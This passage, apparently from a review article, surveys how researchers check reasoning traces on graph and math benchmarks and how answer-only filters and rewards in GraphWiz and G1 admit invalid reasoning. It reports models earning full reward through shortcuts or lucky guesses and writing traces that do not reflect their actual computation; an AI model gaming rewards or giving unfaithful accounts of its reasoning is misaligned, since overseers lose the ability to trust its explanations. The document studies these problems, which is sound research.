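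In mathematics, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) checked both the answers and the steps, or traces, on iGSM, a benchmark of computer-generated word problems. A small model was trained only on valid solutions with up to 15 operations. On new problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers had an invalid trace. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% did (750 of 2,376). Just over half of those 750 traces had no error in format or arithmetic, and the checking program found the fault only by comparing them with the problem. Most often, a step had used the wrong quantity. Every value in iGSM is a whole number from 0 to 22, so two quantities can easily be equal. In one published problem, two quantities equal 21, so a step that used the wrong one would still give the right result.

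### People and models as judges

Most language models reason in ordinary prose, which a program can't easily replay, so researchers often have a person or another model judge the steps. *Rewarding Graph Reasoning Process makes LLMs more Generalized Reasoners* (2025) introduces GraphPRM, a model trained to score each step of a graph solution. In one example, a model wrongly listed node 6 as a neighbour of node 5 in its second step. GraphPRM gave low scores to that step and every later one, up to the seventh.

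A single edge lookup would have found the same error with certainty. A judge is more useful for steps that a program can't interpret, such as an explanation of why no larger clique is possible.

The instructions to the judge also affect what it can find. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) gives a GPT model a mathematics problem, the correct answer and the list of steps, and has it mark each step 1 or 0. Knowing the answer can help the judge find a mistake, but it might also make the judge more lenient towards a solution that reaches the right answer, which is the case of interest here. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* uses a model to find where the final answer first appears and to label what each part of the reasoning is for. Those labels describe how the response is organised,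 but not whether its statements about the graph are true.

Judges also make mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues gave models a question, its answer and a chain of facts, and asked whether the chain was valid. Without examples in the prompt, the models were right between 75% and 93% of the time. Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell to 48% when the prompt included worked examples with reasoning. Vicuna 33B was the most accurate judge, at 93%, although its own reasoning on CWQ scored only 15.9. Current models are probably better judges, but benchmark designers still need to test their judge on the benchmark's problems.

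Even a low error rate in the judge can distort the results when invalid steps are rare. Suppose 5% of correct answers have invalid steps, and a judge catches 90% of these but also wrongly rejects 5% of the valid traces. The measured rate of invalid steps would be 9.25%, almost twice the true figure, and about half of the rejected traces would be valid.

### Turning traces into dependency graphs

Two papers from autumn 2026 represent the reasoning itself as a graph. Each node is a step, and an edge means that one step depends on another. The graph can show how a long response is structured, including where the model combines several results or repeats itself.

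In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) split responses to science questions into steps and had a language model label the dependencies between them. They then trained a graph neural network to predict whether the final answer was correct. The network received the pattern of dependencies but none of the text. Its predictions were right 65% to 71% of the time, depending on which model had written the responses, compared with 58% to 66% for a simpler baseline.

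The network also identified about two-thirds of the redundant steps, but it correctly classified only 7.9% of the steps that GPT-5 Mini had judged invalid. The faulty breadth-first search shows why invalid steps are hard to detect. It visits the same nodes in the same order as the correct search, but one step contains a false statement. To find it, a checker has to read the step and compare it with the graph.

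Banfi and colleagues report 85.3% agreement among several model judges on 95 dependencies. This suggests that the labels are fairly consistent, but the sample is small, and the judges could make the same mistakes. The researchers also looked for the parts of a response that most affected the network's predictions. For correct answers these were often early planning steps, and for wrong answers they were often steps that combined many earlier results. They note that this explains the network's predictions, not how the language model reached its answer.

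*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) tested whether models can produce accurate dependency graphs. It used 2,417 questions that each require several facts and have a known breakdown into smaller questions. When GPT-5 received the smaller questions and their answers, it scored 0.986 out of 1 for connecting them correctly. When it also had to answer them, its connections scored 0.981 but its answers only 0.468. The answer score depends on shared words, so correct answers in different wording may have lost marks. Still, a graph with the right connections can contain wrong statements.

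Building the whole graph from scratch was harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 96% of the expected steps and 89% of the dependencies. On questions with four steps, Llama 3.1 70B recovered 59% of the steps and 34% of the dependencies. An apparent flaw in someone's reasoning could therefore be an error by the model that drew the graph. Liu and colleagues treat these graphs as something the model has written and do not claim that they show its hidden reasoning.

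### Correct methods that differ from the reference

MAGMA assumes that an algorithm has only one correct sequence of steps. This is true when the order of the neighbours is fixed, but a question about shortest paths rarely fixes it. In the six-node graph, a search that takes A's neighbours in the order D, C, B reaches F in its second step. This search is as valid as the one in the table, but it would fail a comparison with the table after the first step.

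Models can also use different algorithms to reach a correct answer. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* shows two correct traces for one graph, and only one of them continues along each route before trying another. In *Boule or Baguette?*, eight of the 52 valid proofs differed from the stored proof.

Replaying a trace avoids much of this problem because the program can accept any order that follows the rules, but it still needs the right set of rules. A replay program for breadth-first search would reject a sound search that started from both ends and met in the middle. A check that only looked up each claimed edge would accept both methods, but it would miss a node removed from the wrong end of the queue. A benchmark can make it clearer which rules apply by naming the algorithm in the prompt, though it then also tests whether the model can follow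 instructions.

### Written steps and the model's actual computation

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes between valid and faithful reasoning. A trace is valid if its steps form a sound argument, and faithful if it reflects what the model actually relied on. The checks described here test only validity, so a model could pass them by finding A–D–F through some other internal process and then writing a perfect breadth-first search to go with it.

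A model can also reach answers reliably while writing steps that make no sense. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on mazes paired with traces from different mazes. It found a valid path in 83.3% of the mazes without loops, although none of its traces were valid. The model trained on correct traces scored 79.9%, and one trained without traces scored 10.0%. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the opening part of each training solution, about 29% of its text. The model still solved 74.9% of the problems with 15 operations, compared with 24.7% for a model that wrote no steps. The written steps evidently helped the model, even though no reader could have followed them.

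An invalid trace therefore shows only that the written argument doesn't establish the answer, not that the answer was a lucky guess. These models were small and had learned from damaged examples, so we can't estimate from these results how often large models behave this way. But the results do make it risky to infer a model's method from its explanation, even when the explanation is correct.

### When a checked witness is enough

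For many purposes, errors in the reasoning steps don't matter if the answer is correct. Someone who needs the shortest route from A to F can use A–D–F once a program has confirmed it, even if the model's reasoning contained an error about E. Rejecting the route because of that error would make the score a worse measure of how useful the answer is.

The steps matter more when the answer has no convenient witness, as with a count of triangles or a claim that a graph has no Hamilton path. They also matter when people use the reasoning itself, for example to teach the method or find a fault in a program. A navigation program that used the faulty breadth-first search would work correctly if it needed only the route to F. If it also saved the notes from the search, it would later send someone to E through B, along an edge that doesn't exist.

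## Number-only checks in training data and rewards

Developers also use final answers to choose which responses a model learns from. Counting an invalid clique as correct because it has the right size makes one benchmark score slightly too high, but if that response goes into a training set, the next model learns to write similar ones.

### GraphWiz's training data

Chen and colleagues wanted GraphWiz to write out its reasoning. Writing thousands of solutions by hand would have taken too much work, so they had other models write them and used the final answer to decide which to keep.

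| Step | Action | Effect on invalid reasoning with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generate 27,000 problems on random graphs and compute the answers | None yet |
| 2 | Have GPT-4 solve each problem three times, after two worked examples | GPT-4 may copy faults in the examples |
| 3 | Keep the solutions with the right answer, fewer than 8,000 | It stays in |
| 4 | Train Llama 2 13B on these and have it solve each problem 30 times | The new model may imitate it |
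| 5 | Keep the right answers again, then pick solutions that differ from one another | It stays in, and an unusual argument is more likely to be picked |
| 6 | Train GraphWiz on more than 70,000 solutions | GraphWiz learns from it |
| 7 | Train GraphWiz further on pairs of better and worse responses | It can serve as the better response |

In step 3, Chen and colleagues treat reasoning as accurate if it is "leading to the correct answer". Only topological sort has a structure as its answer, so for the other eight tasks the filter checks just a word or a number.

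The prompts in step 2 contain the faulty Hamilton path described earlier. In another of their worked examples, the task is to decide whether a graph contains a pattern in which node b points to c, d and e, and c points to d and e. The solution matches node 4 with b and node 7 with c, which requires edges from 7 to 5 and from 7 to 6, but the graph has only the reverse edges, 5→7 and 6→7. The answer "yes" is still right if extra edges are allowed, because node 5 could have been matched with c instead.

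The formula for the share of right numbers that have a valid witness, *A*/(*A* + *hH*), also applies to this filter. Suppose GPT-4 reasons soundly on 20% of yes/no problems and guesses on the rest, with half of the guesses right. The filter then keeps 60% of the solutions, made up of the 20% that are sound and the 40% that are lucky guesses, so only a third of the kept solutions are sound. If the answer were instead a number that guesses got right 2% of the time, about 93% of the kept solutions would be sound.

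About two-thirds of the solutions in the final training set come from the five yes/no tasks, where guessing works best, and only 1% come from maximum flow. Difficulty also affects the mix, since the task with the largest share is finding the heaviest triangle, which has a numerical answer. Chen and colleagues published one false positive from the finished model but no count of invalid solutions in the training data.

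### Preference training

Step 7 uses direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of responses to the same problem. The model learns to make the preferred response *w* more likely and the rejected response *l* less likely. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

−log σ(β log[π(*w*)/π<sub>0</sub>(*w*)] − β log[π(*l*)/π<sub>0</sub>(*l*)]).

π is the probability that the model gives to a whole response, π<sub>0</sub> is that probability before this stage of training, σ(*x*) is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), and β is a constant that controls how far π may move from π<sub>0</sub>. The formula does not refer to the graph, so the result depends on how the developers choose the pairs.

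Chen and colleagues generated 9,000 new problems and had GraphWiz answer each one 20 times. They paired the longest response with the right answer, which they assumed was the most thorough, with a wrong response that closely resembled it. This gave 6,166 pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

If the preferred response is sound, a near-copy with a wrong answer may help the model learn exactly where the error is. But a response can also be long because its reasoning is confused. The false positive described earlier goes over node 3 twice and ends in the right answer, so it could have become a preferred example if it had come up at this stage.

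The rule can reward the less truthful of two responses. Suppose the question is whether one can get from A to F in the six-node example graph. One response is "C is joined to A and to F, so yes", and the other is "C is joined to A but not to F, so no". The second describes the edges correctly but overlooks other routes. A filter on final answers would keep the first and discard the second, and the model would learn to say that C is joined to F when it isn't.

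### GraphWiz's results

Preference training raised GraphWiz's published average over the nine tasks from 55.1% to 65.0% for the version built on Llama 2 7B, and by 4.5 and 6.5 points for the versions built on Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. GPT-4 scored 43.8% with two worked examples. The gains on topological sort are the most convincing because that task requires an ordering of the nodes rather than a number, and all three versions improved by at least 28 points. The Mistral version got much worse at some tasks, falling from 85.5% to 48.5% on subgraph matching.

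Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *G1*, did not reproduce the overall gain when they ran the two Llama 2 7B versions on the same benchmark with their own prompts. Both versions scored almost zero on Hamilton paths, probably because the scorer could not parse their answers. On the other eight tasks, the average was 55.5% before preference training and 55.4% after it, whereas the published scores average 55.4% and 62.6%. The different prompts may explain this, but a gain in reasoning ability should depend less on the prompt than this.

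It is also unclear how much the written reasoning helped the Mistral version. Chen and colleagues compared it with a Mistral model trained only on final answers, and they report an average score of 46.56% for that model. They report the same average for a model trained on one reasoning path per problem, and the two models' scores are also identical on seven of the nine tasks. The task scores listed for the answer-only model average 45.39%, so its row probably contains a copying error, and the comparison should not be used as evidence.

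The Llama 2 comparisons don't have this problem. Training on reasoning instead of bare answers raised the average by about 10 points for the 7B model and 13 for the 13B model. But Chen and colleagues' doubt about guessing still applies. All three label-only models scored exactly 73.75% on cycle detection, perhaps because of another copying error or because they had learned the same simple rule.

More reasoning paths per problem did not always help. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B each scored about eight points lower on the triangle task when Chen and colleagues trained them on the full set of paths instead of one per problem. The researchers suspect that the models overfit to the training problems. A larger share of faulty paths could also explain the drop, and only checking the paths would distinguish the two explanations.

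### G1's rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own responses, so it doesn't need stored solutions. A program gives each response a reward, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. Guo and colleagues used this method to train G1, the family of models that Herbst and colleagues later tested on renumbered graphs. The training set has 2,000 problems for each of 50 tasks, on graphs of 5 to 35 nodes taken from real networks.

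Guo and colleagues describe three kinds of reward but give only example tasks for each, so the table also uses the answer formats in their prompts to place some tasks.

| Reward | Tasks | What an invalid structure can earn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the exact value, otherwise 0 | Node count, and apparently maximum flow, diameter and the cost of the shortest round trip | The full reward, if the number is right |
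| Overlap with the correct set | Common neighbours | Part of the reward |
| 1 if a program confirms the structure, otherwise 0 | Shortest path, Hamilton path | Nothing |

The sample problem for maximum flow shows how easily a model could use wrong reasoning and still earn a reward that checks only the final number. The graph has four edges, 2→5, 3→1, 3→5 and 4→2, and the question is how much can flow from node 3 to node 2. The answer is 0, because the only edge into node 2 comes from node 4, which node 3 cannot reach. A model that wrongly claimed that no edges leave node 3 would also answer 0 and get the full reward.

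The overlap reward is the number of nodes that the model's set shares with the correct set, divided by the number of distinct nodes in the two sets combined. In the six-node graph, the common neighbours of A and E are C and D. The answer C and F has the right size but scores only 1/3, because the two sets share one node out of three. Adding F to the correct pair scores 2/3, even though F is not a neighbour of A. A wrong set can therefore get partial reward, but always less than the correct set.

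The program's check rejects every path that uses an edge missing from the graph. It still gives the full reward to a valid path reached through faulty steps, such as the breadth-first search that wrongly recorded E as a neighbour of B.

#### From rewards to training

In G1's training, the model writes five responses to each problem. A response's advantage is its reward minus the average of the five rewards, divided by their standard deviation. A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If only one response gets the number right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The right response has an advantage of 2 and the others have −0.5. If two responses get the number right, one through sound reasoning and one by luck, both have the same advantage, about 1.2.

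Over many problems, the effects of lucky and unlucky guesses on the model partly cancel out. Suppose 1% of responses are sound and always right, while the rest are guesses that are right 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.307, so a sound response earns 0.693 more than average, while a guess earns 0.007 less on average.

A good shortcut doesn't cancel out like this. If one rule gives the right number 60% of the time, it also scores above average, and the model will use it more. Sound reasoning would earn a higher reward, but if the model uses it only 1% of the time, it appears in only about one in twenty groups of five. If the shortcut is right on every training graph, it earns the same reward as a sound method.

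When all five responses are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Guo and colleagues ran into this on the hardest tasks, so they first trained the models on about 4,500 solutions written by a larger Qwen model. They kept only solutions that reached the right answer, as Chen and colleagues did.

#### Effects on witnesses and reasoning

G1's results on GraphArena are encouraging because GraphArena checks the witness and was not part of the training. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 28.8% to 41.1%. The tasks compared in the table also appeared in training, sometimes in a different format.

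| GraphArena task | Answer required in training | Small graphs, before → after | Large graphs, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | A number | 15% → 63% | 4% → 27% |
| Travelling salesman | A number | 22% → 38% | 0% → 0% |
| Connected components | A number | 79% → 86% | 27% → 31% |
| Shortest distance | A path | 70% → 62% | 44% → 35% |
| Common neighbours | A set of nodes | 84% → 99% | 68% → 84% |
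| Minimum vertex cover | A set of nodes | 21% → 63% | 5% → 39% |

The scores appear to come from 100 problems per task and size, so differences of less than about ten points may be due to chance, but the improvement on diameter is much larger. In training, G1 apparently had to give only the number, yet it became much better at giving a path that proves it. This is good evidence that number-only rewards teach more than lucky guessing. However, G1 trained on all 50 tasks together, and the rewards for valid shortest paths may have helped with diameters.

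Guo and colleagues found that training also changed how the 3-billion-parameter models solved shortest-path problems. Before training, the model sometimes tried Dijkstra's algorithm, which handles edge weights but requires careful bookkeeping, and it made many mistakes. After training, it mostly used breadth-first search or traced a likely route. Breadth-first search ignores edge weights, so in the weighted version of the six-node graph it would return A–D–F instead of the shorter A–C–E–F. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter G1 model's score on GraphWiz's weighted problems rose from 13.5% to 21.0%, which is still low.

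Other results are less reassuring. Guo and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on answers without reasoning, and it averaged 53.8% on their own test set, compared with 59.8% for G1 at the same size. It beat G1 on the two hardest groups of tasks. A model can evidently get many of these answers from patterns in the problems. G1's losses in Herbst and colleagues' renumbering test also suggest that some of what it learned was specific to the training format.

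None of these figures measures how often G1's right answers come with invalid reasoning. In the maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, rewarding valid paths made invalid traces more common for one small model but not for another.

### Reasoning written by an algorithm

Developers can avoid the filter by having an ordinary program solve each problem and record its steps. Ouyang and colleagues did this for their GUNDAM models, using breadth-first search for connectivity, depth-first search for cycles and Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths. They turned the steps into sentences with a fixed template, then had GPT-4 reword the text for variety, which is much easier for a language model than solving the problem.

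Ouyang and colleagues also came close to isolating the effect of faulty reasoning by training the same model, Vicuna-7B, on right answers with different kinds of explanation. In one version GPT-4 wrote the explanations, and the researchers report that it struggled to write accurate ones even when it had the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on NLGraph.

| Training data | Connectivity | Cycle | Shortest path |
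|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 55.5% | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| Answers with GPT-4's reasoning | 87.3% | 56.0% | 12.5% |
| Answers with an algorithm's steps | 91.1% | 93.7% | 37.5% |
| The algorithm's steps, reworded by GPT-4 | 91.1% | 94.8% | 39.1% |

Training on GPT-4's reasoning barely helped on cycle detection, while training on the algorithm's steps raised the score by 38 points. On connectivity, where GPT-4 was more reliable, the two gave nearly equal results. On shortest paths, GPT-4's reasoning seems to have been worse than none, but the test had only 64 problems, and the drop was from 16 right answers to 8. Ouyang and colleagues didn't count the errors in GPT-4's explanations, which may also have differed from the algorithm's steps in length and style. Still, the results fit the view that a right answer doesn't by itself make the reasoning behind it good training data.

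Their theoretical argument is weaker. It rests on the identity

*H*(*a* | *Z*) − *H*(*a* | *Z*, *R*) = *I*(*a*; *R* | *Z*),

where *a* is the answer, *Z* is the model's response and *R* is the reasoning. The left side is the drop in uncertainty about the answer when the reasoning is known, and the right side is the information that the reasoning carries about the answer. But an invalid argument that ends in the right answer carries that information too, so the identity doesn't explain why valid steps worked better.

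In *Less is More*, Shirai, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) also generated the steps with code. They trained Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 4 billion parameters, on four tasks, two of which ask whether one node can reach another. They balanced the answers to these two tasks so that always giving the same answer would score 50%. They trained one version to write the steps and another to give only the answers.

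On graphs like those in training, the two versions had similar scores on the two tasks, with 98% and 99% for the one that wrote steps and 96% and 95% for the other. Shirai and colleagues then tested both on graphs made of either one large ring or two smaller ones. Every node has the same degree and the total number of edges is the same in both cases, so counting doesn't help find the answer. The version that wrote steps scored 99% on both tasks, and the other scored 48%, no better than chance.

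The scorer checked only final answers, so these figures don't show how many of the written steps were valid. On a new task, finding whether a cycle passes through a given node, the model scored only 34.8%. It tended to search correctly but failed to stop when it got back to the starting node, so it often never gave an answer. With 30 further examples it reached 99.4%, compared with 78.0% for a model that had only those examples. A filter on final answers would have discarded the unfinished searches, although most of their content was sound.

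Algorithms can't always write the steps for training data, because an exact search for an NP-complete problem can be far too long to write out. Models trained on valid data can also still produce invalid output, as Puduppully and colleagues found on longer problems.

### Rewards for individual steps

Another approach keeps the model's own solutions but scores each step. *Rewarding Graph Reasoning Process makes LLMs more Generalized Reasoners* introduces GraphSilo, a dataset of graph solutions with labels for whether each step is correct. GraphPRM, the step-scoring model described in the previous section, was trained on these labels.

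GraphPRM can pick the solution with the best steps when a model writes several for one problem, and it can choose the pairs for preference training. A filter on final answers can't distinguish between two solutions with the same right answer, but GraphPRM can prefer the one with sound steps, which avoids the problem with GraphWiz's longest-response rule. The researchers report that both uses improved performance on graph problems and that the benefit extended to mathematics.

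Step scores can bring back the original flaw if the labels depend on final answers. A common automatic method has a model continue from a given step many times and labels the step correct if enough continuations reach the right answer. A step with an invented edge that doesn't change the answer would pass that test. In graph problems, a program can look up every edge a step mentions, so developers can catch such errors before they reach the training data.
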